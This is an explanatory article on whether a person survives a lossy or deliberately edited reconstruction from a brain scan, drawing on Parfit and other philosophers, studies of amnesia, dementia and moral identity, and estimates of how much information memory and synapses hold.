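# Lossy and edited reconstruction of persons: how much can change before the original has died?

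## What are lossy and edited reconstructions of a person?

A reconstruction of a person is a person, either living or running on a computer, built from a stored record of an earlier one, such as a detailed brain scan. Nobody can build one today. Philosophers have argued for decades about a perfect version of the procedure, and transhumanists, who want to use technology to free people from the limits of biology, hope that something like it will one day move human minds onto computers. But real records would have gaps, and whoever did the rebuilding might want to change something. A lossy reconstruction lacks some features of the original (the person at the moment of recording) because the record or the process lost them. An edited reconstruction has features that someone changed on purpose.

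Suppose a machine scans a fifty-year-old woman called Ruth cell by cell, taking her body apart as it goes. Some years later, another machine builds a woman from the scan. She gives her name as Ruth, asks for Ruth's brother and knows her way around Ruth's kitchen. But she remembers nothing of the two years before the scan, when Ruth changed jobs and made a close friend. She is also calmer than Ruth, who used to lie awake over unpaid bills.

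There is a case for saying that Ruth died, that she was injured, or that she changed. The machine destroyed her body, which normally means death. But a driver who loses two years of memory in a crash is considered injured, not dead. And when people grow calmer with age or medication, their friends call it a change, often a welcome one. The three answers are not quite alternatives of the same kind, because calling Ruth injured or changed assumes that she is the woman who woke up.

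### Four kinds of departure from the original

The missing two years look like an omission. The scanner failed to capture the traces of those memories, or the storage lost them, and the builders put nothing in their place. The woman can find out that she has a gap in her memory.

A working brain needs some strength for every connection between its cells, so where the scan has no value, the builders must infer one from the rest of Ruth or from a typical human. This is called infill, and it might explain Ruth's calm. Infill from a typical human makes people more like the average. If the scan missed whatever determined how easily Ruth took fright, and the builders used average values, a woman more anxious than average would come back less anxious.

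A reconstruction may also contain something that was never in the original and that nobody meant to add. A harmless accidental insertion of this kind occurred in an early attempt to recover, from brain scans, the video a volunteer was watching. The program made its picture from a weighted blend of YouTube clips, and stray lettering appeared in some of the results. Some people who saw the footage online mistook the words for the volunteer's subconscious thoughts. Similarly, if the reconstructed Ruth had a vivid memory of a love affair in Trieste that never took place, her friends might well conclude that she had kept it from them.

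The remaining kind is the deliberate edit. An operator notices Ruth's anxiety in the scan and turns it down, thinking she will be happier.

These four differ in how the change came about, which the result alone often doesn't reveal. The same calm could come from infill, an accident or an edit. If the operator deleted the two years because they contained a bereavement, the gap is also an edit, although it feels exactly like an omission to the reconstruction. If a builder uses average values knowing that they will calm an anxious person, and could have done better, that is at least a borderline case of editing.

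### Being the same person and being alike

In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), the British philosopher Derek Parfit used two white billiard balls to distinguish two kinds of sameness. The balls are exactly similar, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two balls and not one. If one is painted red, it is no longer exactly similar to its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. People use both senses when they say that someone is "no longer the same person" since her accident, because they mean that the same woman now has a different character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* draws a similar distinction. When we ask whether someone who has lost much of her memory is still the person she was, we assume that she still exists and are asking what sort of person she has become.

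Fidelity is how closely a reconstruction matches the original, by some stated measure. As the billiard balls example shows, the closeness of the match does not by itself determine whether the woman is Ruth. Fidelity matters to survival only if a person's continued existence depends on passing on mental features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of the psychological-continuity view, on which a future being is you if it inherits its memories, beliefs, preferences and so on from you in the right way.

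These views rely on two relations, connectedness and continuity, which still have the names Parfit gave them in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). He began with direct psychological relations, which hold between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of one lasting trait. Connectedness means that such direct relations hold between a person at two times. It comes in degrees, since the relations can be more or fewer, stronger or weaker. Continuity means that a chain of direct relations links the two times. Someone who cannot remember a certain day twenty years ago has no connection of memory to it, but she may still have continuity of memory with it if on every day in between she remembered the day before.

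An older example, from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*. A boy steals fruit from an orchard. As an officer, he remembers the theft and captures an enemy standard. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the theft. No memory links the general directly to the boy, but overlapping memories connect them through the officer. If direct memory were the test of identity, the boy would be the officer and the officer would be the general, but the general would not be the boy. That is impossible, because if the boy is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the general, then the boy and the general are also the same person. Defenders of psychological views therefore usually base identity on continuity, which can hold through a chain of overlapping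 links even when its ends are not directly connected.

Ruth's case differs from the general's because only one step separates the scan from the woman who wakes. An ordinary life passes through thousands of days, each strongly connected to the next even when little connects the first to the last. If continuity requires a chain of strong connections, Ruth's one step has to be a strong connection. A loss that would count as ordinary forgetting over thirty years may therefore break continuity when it happens all at once.

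Whether a reconstruction is connected to the original person depends on what caused its mental states as well as on their content. In the usual modern definition, a later person is connected to an earlier one only if her mental states were largely caused by the earlier person's. Suppose the builders know that most people in Ruth's town like marzipan, and correctly guess that Ruth did too. The new woman then resembles Ruth in this respect, but the resemblance is not a connection, because Ruth's own liking did not help produce hers. If the builders had instead worked it out from Ruth's shopping receipts, Ruth's liking would have been an indirect cause of the new woman's. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of causal route are good enough.

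Reductionism underlies much of this debate. It is the view that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological relations, with no further fact. Parfit compared learning that someone is the same person to learning that several trees on a hill form a copse. Anyone who already knew about the trees learns only how the word is used. If he is right, then once we know which of Ruth's cells, memories and traits reached the new woman, and how, we know everything that happened, and whether to call her Ruth is a question about description. Many people find that unbelievable when they imagine themselves on the scanner table. They feel that they will either wake up or not, whatever the builders know about the details. Parfit argued that this feeling makes sense only if each of us is, or has, some special all-or-nothing entity such as a soul, and he thought there was no good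 evidence for one.

### The assumption about perfect reconstruction

Anyone who asks how much loss Ruth could survive is assuming that she would have survived a perfect reconstruction, or would have had something as good as survival. If even a perfect copy would be a stranger with Ruth's memories, a better scanner could not bring her back, and there would be no threshold of fidelity to find.

Some people think a person survives a perfect reconstruction, and that it is just a fast way of travelling. Others claim only that it is as good as surviving. Parfit argued for the weaker claim with a surgical case. Every cell in a patient's brain has a defect that will eventually kill him, and surgeons can replace each cell with a healthy replica. In one procedure, they perform a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting the replicas. In a second, they remove the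 whole brain before inserting the same replicas. On the view that a person goes where enough of his brain goes, the patient survives the first procedure and dies in the second, although both produce a brain made of the same new cells. Parfit replied that the order of removal and insertion cannot matter in itself, so if the patient's ceasing to exist consists only in that order, it cannot matter either.

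The philosopher Mark Johnston, whose objection Parfit discusses, would argue the reverse, that the order of operations matters because it determines whether the patient lives or dies. Parfit thought this gave a word more importance than the facts it describes. Parfit's argument will probably not persuade anyone who rejects reductionism, since it works only if the patient's death is nothing more than the facts about the surgery.

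Parfit replaced identity with what he called Relation R. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes it as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity "with any cause", so it can hold between a person and a copy made from a scan. Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar view less formally in a blog post, *What counts as death?* He thinks of himself as replaced at every moment by a new person, whom he cares about because they share a personality, relationships and projects. He would be fine with being vaporised and having a copy built elsewhere, since in his view he is already being replaced all the time.

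Professional philosophers do not agree on any of this. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 35.2% of those who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards survival and 40.1% towards death. For replacing a brain with a digital emulation, the figures were 27.5% and 54.2%. Psychological views of identity had the support of 705 respondents and survival by teletransporter 555, so at least 150 people who favoured a psychological view did not choose survival for the traveller. Some may have skipped the question, but others presumably think that a person survives only if their psychology continues in the original brain.

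The firmest opponents of the idea that reconstruction is survival hold that a person is a living body or a soul. Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that people are material things, most likely organisms, and that a material thing cannot survive the replacement of all its matter at once. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, however long the message. The organism on the scanner table stays there, whole or in pieces, whatever anyone builds from the data. He adds a puzzle about two societies that own the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. One wants the man himself back, and the other wants only a replica, to spare him an exhausting interrogation, but both would have to do exactly the same thing. That is awkward for people who think reconstruction is survival. It is less awkward for those who think it is merely as good as survival, because they can deny that the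 two societies want things that differ in any way that matters. Believers in souls also conclude that the original person does not survive, unless the soul somehow moves to the new body. The new woman's memories could not show that it had, because any replica would be convinced that she was Ruth.

These opponents think Ruth died on the table, or at least that no copy, however good, could have saved her. They can still ask how much of value the procedure lost, which matters for how much of a sister her brother gets back and whether the copy can finish her work. Olson's later *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) asks whether copying a mind to a computer might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us there. Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) takes a middle position, that the type of person survives although the individual does not, and that preserving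 the type may be worthwhile even so.

### Existence, what matters, and wrongs

Whether Ruth was still there afterwards, whether she got what she wanted from surviving, and whether anyone wronged her are separate questions. People treat them as one because the answers tend to go together in ordinary deaths and recoveries.

A person can lose either existence or what matters in survival without losing the other. Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of one brain into two bodies, each half able to support a whole mental life. The original cannot be both of the people who wake up, since one person is not two, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. If only one half had survived the operation, most people who tie identity to the brain would say that the patient had survived. Each of the two people has that same relation to the original, so it is hard to see what either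 lacks that was worth having. The original no longer exists but, if Parfit is right, has lost nothing that matters in survival.

The reverse happens in illness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan holds that a patient in the last stage of dementia is the same individual as the healthy adult she used to be. He also thinks the healthy adult may reasonably care somewhat less about that future than about an ordinary one, because so little of her psychology will remain. On a view like Olson's, someone who receives a donor's brain, along with the donor's memories and plans, might even survive as the same organism with none of her own mental life left.

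Whether Ruth has lost anything that matters depends on whether she should care about continuity or connectedness. If continuity is what matters, and the link across the scan was strong enough, losing two years of memories may take away nothing important. If connectedness is what matters, she has lost something, and the loss grows with each missing memory. Philosophers have also defended giving weight to both. Her calm is harder to explain in terms of connectedness, because people work for years to become calmer, and it would be strange if each success gave them less reason to care about their own future. This supports continuity, though less strongly when the person never wanted the change.

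Whether someone wronged Ruth depends on what others owed her and how they behaved, so the difference between an omission and an edit becomes important here. If a power failure wiped two years from the record despite every precaution, she has suffered a grave loss, but perhaps nobody wronged her. An operator who made her less anxious without asking may have wronged her even if the change did her good, though it is disputed whether such a change could also have harmed her.

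An earlier self can have a complaint even if nobody has died. Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. Afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married, and that her husband now can't release her from a promise she made to someone else. The rebuilt Ruth, well rested and grateful to the operator, is in a similar position when she says she forgives him, because she may not be able to forgive him on the earlier Ruth's behalf.

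## Which parts of a person have to be kept?

Suppose the scan of Ruth had gone much worse. The woman who wakes can talk, add up a bill, follow an argument and feel pain, but she remembers no event from Ruth's life and does not recognise Ruth's brother. Whether Ruth survived depends on which of her features had to be preserved. Even philosophers who agree that survival depends on psychology disagree about which parts of it are essential, so some of them would have to say that this woman is Ruth, and others that Ruth is dead.

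### Memory, character, life story and bare capacity

The oldest answer is memory. On the view associated with the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, a person today is the same as an earlier one if the two share an autobiographical memory (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020, *The moral self and moral duties*). Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body with the prince's awareness of his past life. He thought anyone could see that the man would then be the prince, and would be accountable only for the prince's actions. Memory also has the advantage of being individual. Many people are generous or afraid of dogs, but nobody else remembers Ruth's first day at school from the inside. On this view, the woman who has lost all such memories is not Ruth.

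Parfit's list of connections includes intentions, character, beliefs and values as well as memories. According to Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, Parfit counts two stages of a life as strongly connected only if they share at least half the number of direct connections that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person.

The best argument for the longer list is that memory alone does so little to make someone a particular person. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), part of a philosophy dissertation, imagines a timid, indecisive man with no interest in politics who finds himself remembering Winston Churchill's wartime speeches as if he had given them. These memories hardly turn him into Churchill. The chapter adds that losing all his own memories would not make him Churchill either, so long as enough of his other characteristics remained.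 If that is right, whether the woman with no past is still Ruth depends on what else the scan captured. She may well have half the usual connections if she has Ruth's temper, loyalties and opinions, but she falls far short without them.

It is not obvious how to count half of the connections, though. Ruth's love for her brother and her dislike of broccoli could each count as one connection, or her love could count as hundreds. *The Diachronic Self* ranks the items on the list but doesn't assign them numbers. Memory of facts and events ranks lowest. Everyday beliefs rank just above it, because most of them are fleeting and affect little else. Dispositions such as cautiousness or trust rank higher because they last longer and shape what a person goes on to believe and want. The chapter also adds abilities, which it says most philosophers have left out.

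The philosopher Marya Schechtman objects to treating a person as a collection of separate connections. On her view, people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, and a past experience belongs to someone because it has a place in her story. The story has to make sense and fit the basic facts, so a person can't become Napoleon by telling Napoleon's story as her own. Her view explains, as counting connections does not, why forgetting a quarrel that ended a marriage is worse than forgetting an afternoon in a queue: the quarrel accounts for much of what came after it. The woman with no past has no story to tell, so on this view she is not Ruth, or not yet. Her brother could teach her the facts, and perhaps in time she would take up Ruth's plans as her own. But it would be strange if Ruth's survival of the scan depended on how well those lessons went.

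Of these views, Peter Unger's requires the least to be kept. He separates a person's core psychology, the basic capacities to reason and feel that nearly all humans share, from her distinctive psychology, which is everything that sets her apart from other people, including her memories. On his view, Ruth can lose all of her distinctive psychology and still exist.

The argument for this relies on fear. Suppose Ruth is told that doctors will erase her memories and character tomorrow, then cause terrible pain to whoever is left. Most people in her place would dread the pain as well as the erasure. If that dread is reasonable, Ruth must expect to be there to feel the pain. By this test, the woman left after the erasure is still Ruth if she can reason and suffer.

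This answer is harder to apply to a reconstruction than to an ordinary patient, because nearly everyone has the same core. A record that preserved only Ruth's core would fit almost anybody, and the builders could produce it entirely by infill, without scanning her. Unger avoided the problem by also requiring that the core have continuous physical support, normally from the same brain. He would therefore have denied that Ruth could survive a scan that took her brain apart, however detailed the scan was. Anyone who thinks people can survive as reconstructions has to find something in the record besides the core that ties the new person to Ruth in particular.

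### Amnesia and the loss of half a brain

Some patients have lost almost all memory of the events of their lives. A motorcycle accident in 1981 left a Canadian man, known in the medical literature as K.C., unable to recall any event from his life, although he could still converse, reason and use much of his general knowledge. Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost almost all memory of events after a brain infection in 1985 and kept new memories only for moments. He could still play the piano, and he greeted his wife with joy whenever she came into the room, even if she had only just left it. Doctors treated both men as injured patients, and Wearing's wife still regarded him as her husband.

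If memory alone made the person, those around the two men were wrong to see them as the same people. But the cases don't show that the core is enough, because both men also kept much of what was distinctive about them, such as Wearing's music and his love for his wife. They also kept their bodies and brains, so someone who thinks a person is an organism would expect the same reaction. Ruth's brother can't rely on a continuous body or brain when he meets the woman from the machine.

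People close to amnesic patients are not always so sure. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) mention in *The essential moral self* that the neurologist Oliver Sacks wondered whether a man with the severe memory loss of Korsakov's syndrome had been "de-souled".

Hemispherectomy involves a different kind of loss. Surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the brain, usually a child's, to stop seizures that drugs cannot control. Patients typically have weakness on one side of the body and lose half of their field of vision, but many walk, talk and go to school. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, write that doctors and families say such a patient has survived, and that nobody talks of partial survival. They cite no interviews or records for this, but it is surely how people speak.

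The amount of brain tissue lost, whether large or small, is a poor guide to how much of the person has gone. The half of the brain removed in a hemispherectomy is usually diseased already, and in young children the other half has often taken over some of its work, so the operation doesn't show that a person can lose half of her mind without much harm. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old American, destroying far less of his brain than a hemispherectomy removes. According to Strohminger and Nichols, he had been mild-mannered and responsible and became impulsive and foul-tempered. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage".

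### Experiments on moral change

The change in how Gage treated people seems to be what troubled his friends, but none of the four philosophical answers gives it special weight. Strohminger and Nichols suspected that ordinary people judge identity mainly by moral character, and tested this in several ways.

In their first experiment, 148 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, a man who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Jim either comes through mentally unchanged or loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his life, his desires, or his conscience. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the recipient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when he was unchanged and 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, a difference too small to be meaningful. It was 3.7 when he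 lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience.

The midpoint of the scale was 4, so participants on average leaned slightly towards saying that Jim without his memories was still Jim. They leaned slightly the other way only when he lost his conscience. When asked to explain their answers, 61% of those who read about the lost conscience said that morality gives a person his identity, while 34% of those who read about amnesia said that memory does.

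The second experiment tested smaller changes. The researchers asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently remove one trait and nothing else, and to rate how much each pill would change a person, from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8%, desires 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. Scores also varied widely within each group. Losing memories of commuting scored 21.7%, losing cherished memories of time with one's parents 53.4%, and losing traumatic memories 65.5%. Becoming unable to recognise celebrities scored 18.9% and becoming unable to recognise loved ones 69.0%, although both are failures of the same mental ability.

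Ruth's calm looks like a bigger change on this scale than it might otherwise seem. Participants rated the removal of anxiety at 53.8%, about the same as the loss of those cherished memories.

Two further experiments tested which traits people expect to stay with a person who moves to a new body. In one, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated moral traits as the most likely to go with it, at 4.73, compared with 4.21 for memories, 4.14 for desires and preferences, 2.36 for perceptual traits and 2.19 for bodily ones. The ranking was the same whether or not participants believed in souls. In the other, 118 people imagined someone whose true self had survived reincarnation, and repeatedly chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived with it. They chose honesty in 89% of the trials that included it, and intelligence in 38%.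 Wholesomeness, the least chosen of the ten moral traits, was still chosen more often than creativity, the most chosen of the ten others.

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they successfully replicated this work and added comparisons between morality, ideology and religion. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) found a less simple pattern when they distinguished between moral beliefs. People treated widely shared moral beliefs and memories as more important to identity than preferences or controversial moral beliefs. This is awkward for the view that identity depends on what is distinctive about a person, since a belief that almost everyone holds does little to distinguish Ruth from other people. In this respect the public's answer is closer to Unger's than it first appears, although he was thinking of reason and feeling rather than conscience.

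### Families of people with dementia

Imaginary pills are a weak guide to how anyone would react to a real change, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, recruited through online support groups for three diseases. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, best known for destroying memory. Another 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which in its behavioural form can make people dishonest, inappropriate and indifferent to others. The remaining 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly impairs movement and served as the comparison.

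Respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how far each of 64 traits had changed. They also answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Their average ratings of how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. Across the four questions, frontotemporal dementia differed from ALS by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large gap, and from Alzheimer's by slightly under half a standard deviation. The three groups were about equally impaired in daily life, so overall severity does not explain the difference.

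The researchers then fitted a statistical model to find out which changes were associated with a loss of perceived identity when the others were held constant. For each standard deviation of moral change, perceived identity change rose by 0.73 of a standard deviation. Language problems had a much weaker effect, at 0.15. Amnesia, depression and changes in non-moral personality had no detectable effect. The researchers also found evidence that moral change damaged the relationship because it made the patient seem like someone else.

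Memory may matter more than this result implies. In the model for Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, about half the size of the moral effect, which the paper reports as both 0.52 and 0.56. The memory effect was not statistically significant, but a study of 114 patients could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. The link between the patient's morals and identity may also look stronger than it is, because the same person rated both. A wife worn down by years of insults, for example, may rate both harshly.

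Other research on carers has found something similar, at least about memory. *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* found no correlation between a patient's memory problems and the spouse's sense that the relationship had continued. The paper suggests that changes such as aggression seem more out of character. According to *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, a review of interview studies, some carers felt, like Gage's friends, that the patient had become a different person altogether.

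### What people mean by "not the same person"

A carer who says this usually still treats the person as legally alive. The psychologists Starmans and Bloom used this point in *Nothing Personal* (2018) to object to the whole line of research. They argued that many of the experiments fail to separate personal identity from similarity. Participants who deny that Jim is the same person would not conclude that his debts are cancelled or that he needs a new passport. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* similarly points out that if Gage had gone to the bank after his accident, no clerk would have refused him his money on the ground that he was a different person.

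The objection is strongest against the pill experiment, whose scale ran up to "completely different now". Participants could easily have read that as a question about similarity. In the transplant experiment, they judged whether the man was still Jim, which is harder to read that way. The soul experiment is harder still, since participants were told that Jim's soul had moved and had to say only which traits had moved with it. But what people think a soul carries may reflect what they find most important about someone, and a trait can be important without being necessary.

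Lithuanian allows a neater test because it has separate phrases for being the same individual (*tas pats*) and being just alike (*toks pats*). According to Everett and colleagues, Berniūnas and Dranseika explained the difference to Lithuanian speakers and then asked them about someone who had lost his memories. After the explanation, participants were significantly more likely to agree that he was the same person. At least some of the apparent support for the memory view had therefore come from people who said he was not the same person but meant that he was very different.

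Researchers have since tried something similar with moral change. In four experiments with a total of 2,446 participants, they used simple examples about objects to explain the two meanings, then asked which one applied when a person changed. They concluded that the earlier studies had measured similarity.

Defenders of the moral view accept the distinction but think their findings still hold. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues argue in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* (2018) that similarity cannot fully explain how people judge someone whose moral character has changed. Everett and colleagues looked for evidence in what people think they owe to the changed person. Ruth's brother has duties to her because she is his sister, and he still has them if she dyes her hair. If people who lose their conscience merely become very different, those who love them should feel as obligated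 to them as before.

Everett and colleagues asked 290 Americans to imagine a scientist swapping the brains of someone close to them and a stranger. In one version neither patient changed mentally, in another both lost their memories, and in a third both lost their conscience. When asked which patient was their loved one, 18% answered "neither" in the unchanged version, 32% after the loss of memories and 40% after the loss of conscience. Participants were then told that both patients were dying and that there was medicine for only one. In the unchanged version 7% would save neither, compared with 5% after the loss of memories and 23% after the loss of conscience.

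That apparent evidence of weakened duties may have another explanation, since people might let a remorseless patient die because they think him dangerous, or his life less worth saving, without doubting who he is. The finding also failed to replicate in a second study, in which 288 people had to decide whether to take one of the patients home and care for them until death. The type of mental change made no significant difference to who participants thought the patient was, and losing memories reduced their sense of duty about as much as losing conscience did. Everett and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

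They also reply that identity and similarity can't be wholly separated on a theory like Parfit's, because connectedness includes keeping the same character and attitudes. This is a good reply if the question is what matters in survival. It doesn't help with numerical identity, since a person can become very unlike her earlier self and still be the same individual, just as Parfit's billiard ball is still the same ball after it is repainted.

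The studies are better evidence about what families lose than about whether the patient still exists. A woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger has lost something real, and Ruth's brother could lose it too if the machine returned a sister who remembered everything but was cruel. But if the woman's husband needed painful surgery, she would presumably still expect the man she married to feel the pain. The surveys also record what observers think. Strohminger and Nichols note that moral values may count for less when people judge their own identity, and Ruth's own view before the scan would surely deserve some weight.

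### Why one percentage is not enough

If a builder had promised Ruth a reconstruction that was 98% complete, she would have learned very little, because the missing 2% could have been twenty years of bus journeys or everything she knew about her brother. The pill experiment found a similar difference between failing to recognise celebrities and failing to recognise loved ones.

The obvious repair is to give more weight to the parts that matter more. If *f* is the fraction of each part that came through and *w* is the weight of that part, with the weights adding up to 1, the score is

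*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Suppose one reconstruction keeps all of Ruth's moral character and half of her personal memories, while another keeps all of her memories and half of her moral character. With equal weights, both score 75%. If memory has four-fifths of the weight, the first scores 60% and the second 90%. If moral character has four-fifths, the scores are reversed. The measurements are the same each time, but someone has to choose the weights, and any choice, including equal weights, means taking a position on the disagreement between Locke's followers and the people in the surveys.

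Weighting each part separately also ignores the connections between parts. Chen (2017) proposes that the more a feature is causally linked to a person's other features, the more it defines that person. On that account, Ruth's anxiety might matter a good deal if it also made her careful with money and led her to ring her brother every night, but hardly at all if it only kept her awake. The builders would need to know what depended on her anxiety before they could say how much of Ruth was lost with it.

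Preserving other parts of a person may not offset some losses. If the reconstruction could no longer reason or feel, a perfect store of Ruth's memories would not make up for it, however heavily those memories were weighted. On Unger's view, there is no person without those capacities, so a builder would have to check for them separately before calculating a percentage for the rest.

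## How could the fidelity of a reconstruction be measured?

The builders of the new Ruth could check their work by comparing her brain with the scan, by estimating how much information about Ruth was preserved, or by asking her questions. These checks can give different results. Her brain might match the scan almost everywhere, yet she might have seizures because a few long-distance connections were slightly too strong. Another reconstruction might have millions of misplaced connections and still answer every question as Ruth would have.

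### Comparing the brains

Brain cells pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A physical measure of fidelity could be the share of Ruth's synapses that the new brain has in the right place, together with how closely their strengths match. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what any particular synapse does.

The measure is useful only if memory and character depend on lasting structure rather than momentary electrical activity. Surgery provides good evidence that long-term memory does. For some heart and brain operations, surgeons cool the patient to about 16°C, until brain activity stops, then operate for up to an hour. The patients keep their long-term memories.

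It is less clear which structures matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and the rest had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than of finer molecular detail. But respondents did not reach a consensus on how fine a scan would need to be.

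The researchers also asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which a chemical fixative locks the brain's molecules in place before technicians cool it to a glassy solid. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that, if the procedure went perfectly, the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people held a view near the median. The median estimate for a computer emulation reproducing the original's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if scientists had only general knowledge of how brain cells fire, and 62% if they had also recorded the activity of that individual's own cells. Many respondents evidently thought that even a perfect map of Ruth's synapses might not capture everything about her.

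Only 12.1% of the invited memory specialists and 7.3% of the others responded. One of the three authors also works at the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis means preserving people in the hope of reviving them). But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't especially attract preservation enthusiasts.

Preservation already does well by the physical measure in animals. According to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*, Song developed the aldehyde method and won two Brain Preservation Foundation prizes, one for a rabbit brain and one for a pig brain. The judges required that someone looking at samples under an electron microscope could trace the fibres leading away from each synapse. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that no method had yet achieved this throughout a human brain.

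A brain can look well preserved under the microscope and still have changed during fixation. Song addresses this concern with a 2025 mouse experiment in which researchers imaged part of a living nerve cell, fixed the brain, and then found the same part with its synapses in the same places. This is good evidence that fixation doesn't rearrange the wiring, although her example shows only a short stretch of one cell. Song acknowledges that she is biased in favour of preservation, which her company sells.

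Counting synapses can be misleading because some matter much more than others. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off cells in the visual part of the brain, destroying thousands of synapses. The cells' preference for lines at particular angles did not significantly change. A physical score would fall because of the lost synapses, even though the cells still performed this function.

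### Counting bits

Information theory provides a measure that applies equally to brains, scans and diaries. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how many bits of learned information an adult has in long-term memory by analysing memory experiments rather than the brain itself. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that people in these experiments read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so even a vague memory would improve the score. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material made it possible to allow for lucky guesses.

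Landauer then divided the amount people retained by the time they had spent on it. The result was around two bits per second, ranging from 1.2 for concentrated reading to 2.3 for recognising pictures. Over a seventy-year life this adds up to roughly two billion bits, or 250 megabytes. A separate estimate, based on how many words people know, came to half a billion bits.

Estimates from synapses are far higher. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, measured 288 synapses in tissue from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They used size as a guide to strength. To see how precisely the brain sets size, they compared ten pairs of synapses, each pair connecting the same fibre to the same branch of a receiving cell. Both synapses in a pair should have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size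 reflects imprecision. The typical difference was about 12%, by a standard measure of spread. The researchers divided the full range of sizes into steps of that width and got 24 distinguishable sizes.

If all 24 sizes were equally common, each synapse could hold log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Some sizes were rarer than others, which lowered the figure to 4.1. Song estimates that a human brain has about 250 trillion synapses, which gives a total of around 10¹⁵ bits, half a million times Landauer's two billion. This is a bold extrapolation from ten pairs of synapses in one region, but it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds of thousands to match Landauer's figure.

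The figures differ so much because Landauer estimated what people could show they had learned, while the synapse figure is an estimate of how much the synapses could store. Capacity can far exceed what has been learned if the same information is stored many times, and the brain seems to store things redundantly. Song notes that a single synapse fails to pass on a signal more than half the time, and that cells get round this by making several connections to each other. But ordinary redundancy isn't enough to explain the difference. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* allows for tenfold redundancy and, with a higher count of synapses, still arrives at about 10¹⁵ bits.

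Much of the remaining capacity presumably supports abilities that Landauer's tests did not cover, such as seeing, balancing and, in Merkle's example, riding a bicycle. Landauer thought the excess might itself be useful, because it could explain how people retrieve facts so flexibly. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) quotes his suggestion that the brain may work by "profligate use of capacity".

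Landauer's bits describe what someone has learned, given a working human brain that can use it, so they would not be enough on their own to rebuild Ruth. The essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* asks how much would have to be added to a generic human brain to turn it into a particular person, and argues that it may be surprisingly little. It quotes an estimate of 8,000 terabytes for storing a whole brain at the level of individual cells and connections. If the essay is right, most of what a scanner lost would be the same in everyone, and the builders could get it from anybody. But nobody has a working generic brain to start from, or knows how to give it the features that would make it Ruth's.

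### Asking the reconstruction questions

A behavioural measure avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on how the brain works. Song proposes a strict version, in which two people are behaviourally distinct if an observer can fairly reliably tell them apart, by asking questions or watching what they do, and the difference lasts longer than 24 hours. A reconstruction passes if it is not behaviourally distinct from the original.

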